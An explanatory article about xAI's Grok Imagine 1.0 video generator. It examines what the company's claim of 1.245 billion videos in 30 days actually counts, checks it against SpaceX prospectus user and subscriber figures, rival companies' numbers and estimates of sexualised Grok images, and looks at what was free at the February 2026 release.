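# Grok Imagine 1.0: how much it was used and what was free at its February 2026 release

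## Grok Imagine and the announcement of 2 February 2026

Grok Imagine is an image and video generator from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It turns a typed description or an uploaded picture into a still image or a short video with sound. xAI released version 1.0 on 2 February 2026 and announced it in a short post on the social network X, where it offered longer and sharper clips and reported 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. xAI had offered the previous version for free in October 2025. The February post did not mention a price, and press reports gave different impressions of whether people had to pay.

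### xAI, X and Grok

Musk controls xAI, the social network X (formerly Twitter), and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. Grok is both xAI's family of AI models and the chatbot through which most people use them. xAI acquired X's parent company effective 28 March 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, the day of the Imagine release. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering.

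Two pieces of xAI news came out on the same day. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reported that Musk announced SpaceX's acquisition of xAI that Monday. By early evening in New York, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) was already describing the purchase as a step before a SpaceX share offering. xAI therefore had investors as well as users to impress, which is a reason to check its usage figure but is not evidence against it.

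xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In October, Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). The company's web addresses and software still carry the name xAI, as does everything from the February release.

In the prospectus, SpaceX calls the image and video generation system "Imagine" and describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. People can use Grok, including Imagine, inside X, in a separate app and on its own website. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts X, where users could make a clip and post it without leaving the network, with Google, OpenAI and Runway, which offered their video generators as separate products or to developers. Many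 users of a large social network may try a built-in video generator once out of curiosity, so a high count of videos is less surprising there than it would be for a standalone product.

X and Grok each have free accounts and paid subscriptions. X sells X Premium and the more expensive Premium+, and Grok's subscription is SuperGrok, which has several levels.

### What the tool makes

Grok Imagine can generate a video from a written description, called a prompt (text-to-video), or animate a still picture, such as a photograph or drawing (image-to-video). xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), the page announcing that the system was open to outside developers from 28 January, also describes editing existing footage. A user can add or remove an object, turn a summer scene into a winter one, or redraw the whole clip in another visual style.

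The system generates sound together with the picture, which xAI calls "native" audio. A clip can include dialogue, sound effects and music, so the user doesn't have to find a soundtrack or synchronize it with the video. Synchronizing is much of the difficulty, because speech has to match lip movements and the sound of a door slamming has to come when it shuts.

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* notes that xAI published nothing about the technology under version 1.0 or how it built the model. xAI's later developer documentation, *Video Generation*, describes how the successor, version 1.5, makes a video from text alone. The model first draws an opening frame from the prompt and then animates it. xAI gives this account only for version 1.5 and its cheaper variant, so it is at best a hint about how the February model works.

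Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured an average wait of 110.1 seconds per video for Grok Imagine 1.0, compared with 448.4 seconds for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and 89.2 seconds for Kling 2.5 Turbo. Each finished output is one generation, and a user who dislikes the result can change the prompt and ask for another.

Two settings matter for everything that xAI advertised in February: resolution and clip length.

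A digital video is a series of still frames, each a grid of coloured dots called pixels. The number in "720p" is the number of rows in the grid. A widescreen 720p frame is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, or 921,600 pixels in total. A 480p frame is about 854 by 480, or roughly 410,000 pixels. xAI's documentation labels 480p "standard definition", 720p "HD quality" and 1080p "full HD quality". So 720p is the lowest resolution that normally counts as high definition. It looks clearly sharper than 480p on a laptop or television, but the difference is smaller on a phone. It was not a technical record in 2026, and the version 1.5 model has since gone up to 1080p.

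Clip length is the longest video that the system will return for one request. People make longer videos by joining clips together. TechSpot (2026) described a 50-second film by Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, in which an android wakes, flies over a landscape and plays the cello to a large audience. A film of that length needs at least five clips with a ten-second limit, or at least nine with a six-second limit. The maker also has to keep the android's appearance consistent from one clip to the next.

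xAI tells developers that longer clips and higher resolutions take longer to generate, and as late as November 2026 it kept 480p as the default for them, partly because it is faster. At the same number of frames per second, a ten-second clip at 720p contains about 3.7 times as many pixels as a six-second clip at 480p. The computing work need not rise in the same proportion, but it does rise, so length and resolution are obvious things for a company to limit in a free service.

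### What xAI wrote

The launch post is a few lines long, and Social Media Today (2026) and TechSpot reproduced it in identical wording. xAI called version 1.0 "our biggest leap yet" and listed its new features as "10-second videos, 720p resolution, and dramatically better audio." It then claimed that "Imagine has generated 1.245 billion videos in the last 30 days alone." The post ended with "Try it now", a link and a sample video.

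xAI's usage sentence counted the videos that Imagine had generated and gave no number of users. Several reports made users the subject instead. TechSpot wrote that users had created the videos, and dev.ua's *xAI has updated its image and video generation tool Grok Imagine* says that users generated them. The paraphrase is natural, but it shifts attention from the tool's output to the people using it. The 30 days ran from about 3 January to 1 February, before the release, so the figure cannot measure the popularity of version 1.0.

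xAI did not state in the post who could use the new settings, in which countries, on which kind of account or at what price. The company published more posts the same day, and the ones that TechSpot reproduced describe smoother motion, sharper detail and better handling of prompts, including follow-up prompts that refine an earlier result. They don't mention price either. Musk shared the announcement and added that version 1.0 "is now in wide release", according to Storyboard18. That phrase comes from cinema, where it means that a film is showing in many places and does not imply free admission.

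Press reports left different impressions of whether Grok Imagine 1.0 required a subscription. TechSpot reported that X users could now make clips of up to ten seconds at up to 720p, and did not mention a subscription. LatestLY's *Grok Imagine 1.0 Launched* directed readers to grok.com/imagine and described the release as available to users. Social Media Today wrote that its readers might get some impressive videos out of Grok, then added, "If you're a paying X user." This was an aside in an article mostly about something else, and the writer did not specify which subscription or features were meant.

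In late 2025, people on X used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Several countries responded with investigations or bans. TechSpot cited an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok had produced about three million revealing pictures, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. Nobody had published a matching estimate for video. Social Media Today responded to the 1.245 billion figure by asking how many of the clips were sexual and how many showed people who would not have wanted to appear in them. xAI gave no breakdown of the figure.

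X responded to the scandal with new limits, and dev.ua had earlier reported X's announcement that it would close image generation to free accounts. The free offer was therefore already changing before version 1.0 appeared, so older promises about it are a poor guide to what was free in February.

### What changed from the earlier version

The previous release was version 0.9, which xAI announced on 7 October 2025 as a large step up from version 0.1. xAI did mention price in that announcement, describing the model as "available for free on all our products" (reproduced in Startup Recipe, 2025).

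| | Version 0.9, October 2025 | Version 1.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | about 6 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Resolution | lower than 720p | up to 720p |
| Sound | generated with the picture | generated with the picture, with better quality |
| Price in xAI's launch post | free on all products | not mentioned |

Much of the later confusion starts with the last row. Anyone who remembered the October post had some reason to read "Try it now" as the same offer with a better model. xAI did not repeat the promise in February, but the February post did not withdraw it either.

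KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, contrasted the new ten-second length with a six-second limit for free users, which it described as current at the time of the launch. Six seconds may therefore have been both the usual length under the old version and the limit for free accounts under the new one. If so, the increase from six seconds to ten did not apply to free users.

Grok Imagine 1.0 improved on the audio in version 0.9, which could already make a character speak or sing with matching lip movements, as Startup Recipe reported in October. xAI said the audio had improved "dramatically" but gave no measurement, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. KOCPC called the sound effects the most praised part of the update. Speech was weaker. TechSpot found that the lips still did not match the words well in the two clips with voiced characters that xAI had chosen to show off the new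 audio, and dev.ua made the same observation. Companies pick their best examples for a launch, so ordinary users probably saw worse results.

The extra seconds could also reduce quality. Oliver Campbell, who works for the games company Capcom, posted a clip of a cartoon character in a fast, realistic scene. He was impressed that the mixture held together at speed, but added that the picture degrades over time and "gets very messy at 10 seconds". This is one person's experience with a demanding scene, but it suggests that the last few seconds of a ten-second clip were not always worth having.

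Blind comparisons give a more favourable picture of the model as a whole and show that it was competitive at release. Artificial Analysis ranks models by asking the public to choose the better of two videos without knowing which model made which. Version 1.0 entered that ranking in first place, both for video from text and for video from a still image. On a rival ranking, LM Arena, it came first for video from images and fourth for video from text, with narrow gaps between the leaders. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports both results and discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, has invested in Artificial Analysis. His investment is a minor worry, since LM Arena also placed the model first for video from images.

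The two main questions are what a count of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days shows about how much people were using Grok Imagine, and who could make a ten-second 720p clip for free on 2 February 2026.

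## What the figure of 1.245 billion videos counts

The figure most likely counts the finished clips that Grok Imagine produced between about 3 January and 1 February 2026, nearly all of them with the model that came before version 1.0. This is an interpretation of one sentence in a launch post, since xAI gave no definition or method with the number. Some other readings are plainly wrong, and several of them were published.

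### Clips, not people or views

Each finished video adds one to the total, whether or not anybody keeps it. Tom's Guide's *You can make your photos talk and move*, a set of instructions for the earlier version, describes a finished clip playing on a loop in the app, where the user could mark it as a favourite, save it to the phone, share it on X or Instagram, or do nothing. The total doesn't depend on how many people watched a clip, or on whether fifty clips came from one person or from fifty.

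The 1.245 billion videos presumably include no still images, which xAI appears to count separately. At a staff meeting that xAI made public in February, a presenter gave figures of 6 billion images in 30 days and close to 50 million videos a day, according to a machine-made transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026). TechBriefly's *xAI details product roadmap for Grok and Macrohard in public video* (2026) gives the same two numbers. The presenter also said that Imagine was by then part of every xAI product, so the total probably combines the Grok app, the website and X.

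xAI stated the number to four digits, which suggests that someone read it off an internal system and did not estimate it. That is mildly reassuring about the adding up. It does nothing to clarify what the system was adding.

### The month before version 1.0

Version 0.9 made almost all of the 1.245 billion videos, so most would have been about six seconds long and fairly low in resolution. Tech Dev Notes' *Imagine* (2025), which describes the tool in September 2025, a month before version 0.9, gives a frame size of 464 by 688 pixels, roughly a third as many pixels as a 720p frame. Version 0.9 may have used a somewhat different frame size, but it was still below 720p.

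Some of the counted videos may have come from the newer model if the API already ran it. xAI opened the API to outside developers on 28 January, so it was available for five days of the 30-day window. Even two million API videos a day, a generous guess for a product in its first week, would have made up less than 1% of the total.

By January people could also make a video from a typed description alone. Until November 2025 a Grok video had to start from an image, as PiunikaWeb's *Grok now supports text-to-video generation* (2025) explains.

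January was also an unusual month for Grok. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and large numbers of users then asked the chatbot's public account on X to alter photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, against 311,762 in the nine days before. The 30-day window began in the middle of this fourteenfold rise. Nobody has published a similar daily series for videos, so it is unclear how much the same surge in demand raised the video count. TechBriefly says that xAI's usage totals are hard to separate from the surge of deepfake pornography on X. However, the rate that xAI gave at its February meeting was higher than the January average, which suggests that the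 January videos were not mostly the result of a short-lived trend. This is weak evidence, because the release of version 1.0 could also have kept the rate up.

### What xAI left undefined

Working out how many of the 1.245 billion videos somebody actually wanted would require knowing how xAI counted at least five kinds of output.

The total may count the same clip more than once. Tech Dev Notes reported that the iPhone app made four versions of each video, identical except for the soundtrack. If xAI counted each version as a video, one iPhone request added four to the total. If every request had worked that way, 1.245 billion videos would amount to about 311 million distinct clips. That is an extreme case, since the detail dates from September 2025 and applies only to iPhones, and xAI may well have counted the four versions as one video.

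Repeated attempts produce extra videos. Tom's Guide describes a Redo button that made Grok "have another go" at the same picture. Video generators are erratic, and trying again is a normal part of using one. A person who needs nine six-second clips for a short film and tries each of them three times makes 27 videos for one film.

The total would include some videos that users had not quite asked for. In the version that Tom's Guide describes, Grok began making a video as soon as a user opened the Imagine tab and picked a photograph, before the user had typed a prompt or pressed a "generate" button. The option to write a prompt came afterwards, in a menu beside Redo. Someone who wanted a particular scene would therefore get an unwanted video first and then make the one they wanted, adding two to the total.

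Other changes also made it very easy to start a video. LatestLY's *Grok Imagine Update* describes a feature that turned a picture from the user's gallery into a video with one tap in the main feed. Social Media Today reported that X added a "Make video with Grok" option to still images. The presenter at xAI's February meeting told staff that they could press and hold any image in the X app to turn it into a video. Users at least made these videos deliberately, but doing so took about as much effort as liking a post.

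It is unknown whether automatic generation was still on by default in January 2026. The consumer FAQ from xAI (2025) is dated 12 May 2025, before Imagine existed, and refers people who use Grok on X to a different help centre. xAI's *Video Overview* is written for developers, whose software has to request each video explicitly, and it doesn't cover the consumer app. Neither document explains how xAI counts videos. There is good evidence that Imagine generated videos automatically at some point before version 1.0, but none about what share of the 1.245 billion were automatic.

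Blocked and failed requests probably matter less. PiunikaWeb (2025) collected complaints in December from people whose prompts were blocked or whose clips had sudden zooms and stiff, robotic movement. The flawed clips would still count because they are finished videos, but a blocked prompt produces no video, so xAI could hardly say that Imagine had "generated" one. It is less clear how xAI counts requests that expire or videos that fail review. In its system for developers, a program submits a request and checks back until the request is either done or expired. xAI says that videos are subject to review under its content policy, but not whether the review comes before or after the system makes the clip. If it comes after, the company may hold finished videos that the user never saw. A total based on requests would be higher than one based on delivered files.

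Edits and extensions raise a similar problem. According to the *Video Overview*, a developer can ask for a new video, a changed version of an existing one, or a continuation of an existing one from its last frame. Each request returns a video, and for a continuation that video includes the original clip as well as the new part. Someone who makes a six-second clip and extends it by six seconds therefore has two files, one of six seconds and one of twelve, which would be two videos in a count of outputs. xAI does not state how many people used these functions in January, and many app users may not have had them.

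Most of these uncertainties imply that people wanted and kept fewer than 1.245 billion clips, perhaps far fewer. They don't make xAI's statement false. If the company counted every finished file, it accurately reported how many videos its tool "generated", but the figure shouldn't be read as a measure of popularity.

### Per day, per second and in years of footage

The total is easier to grasp in smaller units.

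| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Videos per day | 1.245 billion ÷ 30 | 41.5 million |
| Videos per hour | 41.5 million ÷ 24 | about 1.73 million |
| Videos per second | 41.5 million ÷ 86,400 | about 480 |
| Total footage at six seconds each | 1.245 billion × 6 seconds | about 7.5 billion seconds |
| The same footage in years | 7.47 billion ÷ 31.5 million | about 237 years |

The first three results follow directly from xAI's figure. They are averages, and the system must have been busier at some hours than at others. The last two assume that videos averaged six seconds, the usual length in the earlier version, because xAI has not published an average. The footage would come to about 197 years if the average was five seconds, and about 395 if it was ten. Any footage used in several clips that differ only in their sound is counted more than once.

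At 480 videos a second and six seconds each, Imagine was producing around 48 minutes of footage every second. A very rough estimate suggests that xAI had enough hardware for the claimed output, particularly because the clips were small and short. Tech Dev Notes gave a waiting time of about 17 seconds per video in September 2025. If that still held in January, the system had roughly 8,200 videos in progress at an average moment (480 × 17). xAI has not disclosed how many chips work on one video, but at eight, a common number in a single AI server, the load would be about 65,000 chips. Musk told the February meeting that xAI had been the first company to build a training cluster of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and that it was close to the equivalent of a million, though training and serving users are different jobs.

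### How press reports changed the claim

The crudest error in reporting the figure is replacing the decimal point with a comma. The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) puts Imagine's output over 30 days at "1,245 billion videos", directly above a copy of xAI's post with the correct number. In English a comma separates thousands, so the phrase means 1.245 trillion, a thousand times too many. That would be 41.5 billion videos a day, or about five for every person on Earth. In Russian, German and many other languages the comma marks the decimal and "1,245 billion" would be right, so readers of a translation may need to check which convention it uses.

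AI Productivity's *xAI's Grok Imagine Now Generates 10-Second Videos With Synced Audio* gives the correct total of 1.245 billion videos and the correct daily average of 41.5 million, but wrongly says the videos were made after version 1.0 came out on 2 February. It therefore presents a statistic about the old six-second clips as proof of demand for the new ten-second ones. The article comes from a minor site and may have had few readers, but anyone reading xAI's post could easily make the same mistake, because the post put the new features and the old total in consecutive sentences.

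TechSpot changed xAI's wording more subtly, by saying that users, rather than the tool, generated the videos. xAI's wording better fits videos that started automatically when someone picked a photograph. Journalists are not solely to blame for the change, since the presenter at xAI's own meeting also said that users were generating the videos.

Social Media Today also insisted on "generate" rather than "create". Its writer argued that the clips rework material already on the internet, so the people who order them aren't creating anything. This argument is about art and doesn't affect the count.

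### Sexual clips and people who had not agreed

Social Media Today's more serious objection is that the total doesn't show how many clips were sexual or depicted people without their consent. These are separate questions, because a sexual clip can show an invented character, and a clip can humiliate a real person without being sexual.

The best-known number from those weeks is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's (CCDH) estimate, published on 22 January 2026, that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the group used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X. Conger and colleagues date the images from 29 December to 8 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as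 the end date, but its rate of 190 sexualised images a minute fits an 11-day period, which suggests the 8th.

CCDH classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. In the sample, 12,995 images (65%) met this definition. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's table, which applies that share to all 4.6 million images to estimate that 3,002,712 were sexualised. The group also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images in the full set, which gives an estimate of a little over 23,000 such images.

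With a random sample of 20,000, the main result has a sampling margin of error below one percentage point, or about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer cases, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors add further uncertainty, since a computer will sometimes misjudge a person's age from a picture.

The definition affects the result more than chance does. Conger and colleagues made their own estimate from 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their figure, which they called conservative, was at least 41%, or 1.8 million images. It leaves out men, whom CCDH's figure includes. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research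 group AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images. The three studies used different tests and got different shares, but all the shares fall between two-fifths and two-thirds of what the account was posting.

None of these percentages measures consent. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people in the images had agreed to the edits. If a woman asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her on a beach in a bikini, the image would count toward the three million. Victims' reports leave no doubt that many images were made against people's wishes, but the estimate does not show how many.

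CCDH's research is relevant to the video total because it covers the same company's tools and overlaps with xAI's 30-day count for six days, from 3 to 8 January. It shows that many people were using Grok for sexual pictures as the count began, and some of them probably tried video as well.

CCDH's sample does not give a percentage for the videos. Multiplying 1.245 billion by 65% gives about 809 million sexual clips, but that estimate is unsupported. CCDH sampled only still images that the chatbot's account had posted publicly, mostly while one kind of request was unusually popular. People made Imagine videos largely in the app, on the website and through menus on X, where the result could stay private.

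The public posts were also a tiny part of xAI's image output. In February, xAI reported 6 billion images in 30 days, a rate of about 2.2 billion in 11 days. The 4.6 million images behind CCDH's estimate are about 0.2% of that. The two figures cover different periods, and output may have been lower in early January, but the gap is too wide for the sample to represent even Grok's images as a whole.

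The share among private videos could have been lower, because many people were animating pets, memes and family photographs. It could also have been higher. X restricted image generation by its public Grok account during January, but Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Imagine had also offered a "spicy" mode for adult material since 2025, although Tech Dev Notes reported in September 2025 that the mode did not work on photographs that users uploaded.

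Even a very small share of Imagine's videos would be a large number. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 such videos at its peak in 2023. Imagine would have produced as many in 30 days if one in every 29,000 of its videos had been of that kind.

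## Checking the figure against user numbers and rivals' counts

The figure of 1.245 billion videos is plausible. It works out to about 14 videos a month per Grok user, which is not a lot when one tap could start a video, and SpaceX later reported an even higher rate to investors. How many people made the videos is still unknown. Almost all the numbers available for checking come from the company itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an outside count would be.

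### How many people used Grok

In its prospectus, SpaceX gives user numbers for two dates, one just before the 30-day window and one two months after it.

| | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users of X and Grok combined | 520 million | 550 million |
| Those who used Grok's AI features | 89 million | 117 million |
| Paying subscribers | 4.9 million | 6.3 million |
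| Subscribers through X | 4.1 million | 4.4 million |
| Subscribers through Grok | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |

All of these are approximate, and the December subscribers don't quite add up because of rounding.

SpaceX defines a monthly active user (MAU) as someone with a registered X or Grok account who interacted with either service, in a web browser or mobile app, at least once in the 30 days ending on the date of measurement. The company uses sign-in data to avoid counting people twice if they use both services, but warns that this may miss some duplicates and that the result "should be viewed as an estimate of unique users".

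SpaceX distinguishes Grok's users from others by where requests to its servers come from. The 89 million probably includes both people who asked the chatbot one question in December and people who made videos every evening. The company gives no separate number for Imagine.

SpaceX also reports about 1.3 billion "supported accounts" that were active on X or Grok at some point in the previous 12 months. That number happens to be close to the 1.245 billion videos, but this doesn't mean each account made about one video, because the accounts were counted over a year and the videos over 30 days. SpaceX warns that the total may include fake, spam and bot accounts.

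### Videos per user

Dividing the videos by each group of users gives very different averages.

| Group | Videos each, December base | Videos each, March base |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone active on X or Grok | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Users of Grok's AI features | 14 | 11 |
| All paying subscribers | 254 | 198 |
| Subscribers through Grok only | about 1,380 | about 655 |

The December base is the better one, but its 30 days ran from 2 to 31 December, before the video count began around 3 January. The March base covers 2 to 31 March, by which time Grok had 28 million more users. If the number of users grew steadily between the two dates, it was about 99 million on 1 February, which gives an average of 12.6 videos each. The surge in image requests at the start of January may have brought people in sooner, which would make the average slightly lower.

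An average of fourteen videos in 30 days is about one every two days, which is plausible. An average of 500 would be good reason to suspect an error or a very strange way of counting. But the figure would also be plausible if it were twice as high or half as high, so the ratio can't confirm the exact number.

The ratio also doesn't describe a typical user, because many of the 89 million must have used Grok only to ask questions. The average for people who did make videos depends on how many of them there were:

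| Share of Grok's December users who made a video | People | Videos each in 30 days | Videos each per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89 million | 14 | 0.5 |
| Half | 44.5 million | 28 | 0.9 |
| One in ten | 8.9 million | 140 | 4.7 |
| One in fifty | 1.8 million | about 700 | 23 |

The first three rows describe believable behaviour. A person who makes five videos a day may be trying one idea several times. The last row is possible for enthusiasts but hard to believe as an average for nearly two million people. The total is therefore equally consistent with several million keen video makers and with tens of millions of occasional ones.

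A small group could also have made a large part of the total. If 1% of Grok's December users, or 890,000 people, made 20 videos a day, they would have produced 534 million in 30 days, or 43% of the total. The other 99% would have needed to average only eight each over the same period. Heavy use by a minority is common in online services, so a split like this is more likely than 89 million people making 14 videos each, though the real split could be much more or much less extreme.

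SpaceX's definition of an active user leaves some people who made videos out of the 89 million. It excludes anyone without a registered account, as well as developers who called the model from their own software rather than using a browser or mobile app. Both groups were probably small, and the API had been open for only a few days when the window closed.

### Could paying subscribers have made them all?

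If only paying subscribers had made videos, they would have averaged 198 each based on the March subscriber count, or six to seven a day. Based on the December count, the average would have been 254, or eight to nine a day. That seems too many for the whole group, most of whom subscribed through X. SpaceX says X's subscriptions offer extra features, fewer advertisements and priority in using Grok, so many subscribers may have had little interest in video. If half of the December subscribers never opened Imagine, the other half would have had to average about 17 videos a day.

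This suggests that free users made a substantial part of the total, which fits with xAI offering the previous version for free. But it isn't proof, because xAI may have counted the four soundtrack versions of an iPhone clip separately. In that case, 254 videos could have come from as few as 64 requests, or about two a day, which subscribers could easily make.

Subscribers were certainly a small minority of Grok's users, at 4.9 million against 89 million users in December, or about one for every 18. Some of the 4.9 million may not have used Grok at all. Social Media Today calculated from the March numbers that fewer than 1% of X's users were paying for X Premium. These shares can't be applied to videos, because a subscriber with a higher daily limit could make far more of them than someone with a free account.

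### Most videos probably never appeared on X

SpaceX puts daily posts on X at about 350 million. Imagine made an average of 41.5 million videos a day in January. If people had posted all of them on X, Grok videos would have made up about 12% of posts, and anyone scrolling through X would have seen them constantly.

The comparison is rough because SpaceX defines daily posts unusually broadly, counting replies, reposts, quotes and some of what Grok generates for users. Reposts matter most, because one popular video can be reposted thousands of times. Even so, the gap between what Imagine made and what a person would normally see on X suggests that most clips were kept private, shared on other apps or abandoned. The number of Grok videos seen in public is therefore a poor guide to the total.

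### Two billion videos a month

In the business section of the prospectus, SpaceX writes that Imagine produced "approximately 10 billion images and over 2 billion videos per month, on average" in the quarter ending 31 March 2026. This is the closest thing to a second count of the videos, and the quarter includes the whole of xAI's 30-day window.

Two billion a month is an average over three months, so the quarter's total was more than 6 billion videos. Subtracting the 1.245 billion that xAI reported leaves at least 4.755 billion for the other 60 days, nearly all of them after version 1.0 was released. Both figures can be true only if daily output almost doubled, from 41.5 million videos in the earlier period to about 79 million.

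Output seems to have been rising. The presenter at xAI's February meeting put it at close to 50 million videos a day. But if it stayed at that level for the rest of the month, March would have needed about 107 million a day to bring the quarter's average to 2 billion a month. Doubling in a few weeks is fast, but possible for a new version of a tool that a large social network was promoting to its users.

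The company may also have counted more things in the prospectus than in the February post, such as videos that outside developers made through the API. Imagine's reported image count rose about 67%, from 6 billion in 30 days at the February meeting to an average of 10 billion a month in the prospectus. Its reported video count rose at least 61%. The similar increases suggest a common cause, which could be either real growth across the whole product or a wider definition that affected both images and videos.

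The subscriber numbers make real growth more believable. Grok's own subscriptions more than doubled between December and March, but part of the rise may come from SuperGrok Lite, which SpaceX includes in the March count and doesn't mention in the December one. The number of people using Grok's AI features rose by 31%, much less than the number of videos did, so the average user must have been making more videos unless the counting changed.

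The prospectus is weak evidence that xAI did not exaggerate in February. Its average for the quarter is more than 60% higher than the January figure, which would have been awkward to report if the company had inflated its January output. But SpaceX probably took both numbers from the same internal systems, so any overcounting in the post would also affect the prospectus.

### Did the company have enough chips?

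On a rough estimate, the January output would have kept about 65,000 chips busy. SpaceX lists three large groups of Nvidia chips at its data centres: about 100,000 H100s, 110,000 of the newer GB200s and 110,000 GB300s. Imagine would have needed around a fifth of these, or about a third at 2 billion videos a month.

Imagine had to share these chips with training and the chatbot, and SpaceX doesn't say when each group came into use. The estimate also assumes eight chips and a 17-second wait for each video. If the chips had been busy for the whole 110 seconds that Artificial Analysis measured for version 1.0, 2 billion videos a month would have required nearly 680,000 chips, more than twice as many as SpaceX lists. So the waits must have included time in a queue, or most videos must have used less computing power than those Artificial Analysis requested. Short clips at low resolution would fit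 the second explanation. The chip count is too uncertain to show more than that the January total was physically possible.

### A securities filing against a post on X

A number in a prospectus deserves more trust than the same number in a launch post. Under US law, a company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in a registration statement, even if the mistake was innocent. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, so lawyers have a reason to ask where each number came from. An investor who sues over a misleading social media post normally has to show that the company knew the post was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

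The reported number of X and Grok users was lower once the company had to define it for investors. In January 2026, while announcing a funding round, xAI said the two services had about 600 million monthly active users combined. SpaceX later gave the combined number for 31 December as about 520 million, which is 80 million lower. Much of the gap could come from counting people twice if they used both services, or from including visitors without an account.

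There was no similar fall for Imagine's videos, which counts in favour of the February figure. But legal liability protects readers less here than it does for revenue. The law is concerned with errors that would matter to an investor, and SpaceX was offering about $75 billion of shares while earning most of its money from rockets and satellite internet. A court probably wouldn't care whether Imagine made 2 billion videos a month or 1.7 billion. SpaceX also had an obvious interest in making its AI products look popular, and its glossary defined a monthly active user and a daily post but not a video.

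Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, called the user numbers the first "SEC-audited" numbers for X and Grok since Twitter left the stock market in 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator with which companies file prospectuses, doesn't audit companies. Its staff review filings and can ask for changes, but the cover of the SpaceX prospectus carries the usual warning that the SEC has not "passed on the adequacy or accuracy" of the document.

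Independent accountants audit a company's annual financial statements, which cover items such as revenue, debts and cash, but monthly active users and counts of generated videos appear elsewhere in the prospectus, as the company's own numbers. Even financial figures in a filing may be unaudited. The balance sheet in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to 30 September, is marked unaudited, as is normal for quarterly reports. "Reported in a securities filing" is an accurate description of the 89 million Grok users and the 2 billion videos a month.

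### Google's and OpenAI's numbers

Rivals have published less, and mostly about earlier periods. Google offers its video model Veo in its Gemini app and in Flow, a filmmaking tool. On 10 July 2025 Google said people had made more than 40 million videos with Veo 3 there over the previous seven weeks. On 23 July Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that the total since May had passed 70 million.

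| Company | Period | What it counted | Total | Rate per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | seven weeks to 10 July 2025 | Veo 3 videos in Gemini and Flow | over 40 million | about 24 million |
| Google | 20 May to 23 July 2025 | Veo 3 videos | over 70 million | about 33 million |
| xAI | 30 days to about 1 February 2026 | Imagine videos | 1.245 billion | 1.245 billion |
| SpaceX | January to March 2026 | Imagine videos | over 6 billion | over 2 billion |

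Taken at face value, the figures put Imagine's video output in January 2026 at about 40 to 50 times the rate that Google reported for the previous summer. Much of the gap comes from differences between the products. Veo 3 was new, and in the Gemini app Google offered it to paying subscribers with tight daily limits. Its clips lasted eight seconds, against about six for most of Imagine's. Veo 3 users had to type a prompt, whereas Grok had started some videos automatically. The dates are also half a year apart, and use of such tools was growing quickly.

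The comparison supports only the conclusion that a company offering short, low-resolution clips for free inside a social network will produce far more of them than one selling a few better clips to subscribers. It doesn't show that Imagine had 40 times as many users as Veo, or that people liked its videos more.

OpenAI's best-known number for Sora, its video generator, is a count of app downloads, not videos. In October 2025 Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said the new Sora app had reached a million downloads in less than five days. The app was for iPhones in the United States and Canada at the time, and users needed an invitation. Because a download might lead to no videos or to hundreds, there is no sensible way to convert that count into a number comparable with 1.245 billion.

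Imagine may well have produced more clips than any rival in January 2026. But ranking the tools by popularity would require knowing how many people used each one over the same period, and ideally how many came back.

### Losses, layoffs and the end of Sora

Despite the large number of videos, Grok was not a leader among AI products, and its parent's AI business was not profitable. *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune after the share offering, reported that Grok's adoption trailed that of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The article cited an analyst's estimate that 71% of SpaceX's $2 trillion value rested on AI, and its headline called Grok's numbers "almost comical" by comparison.

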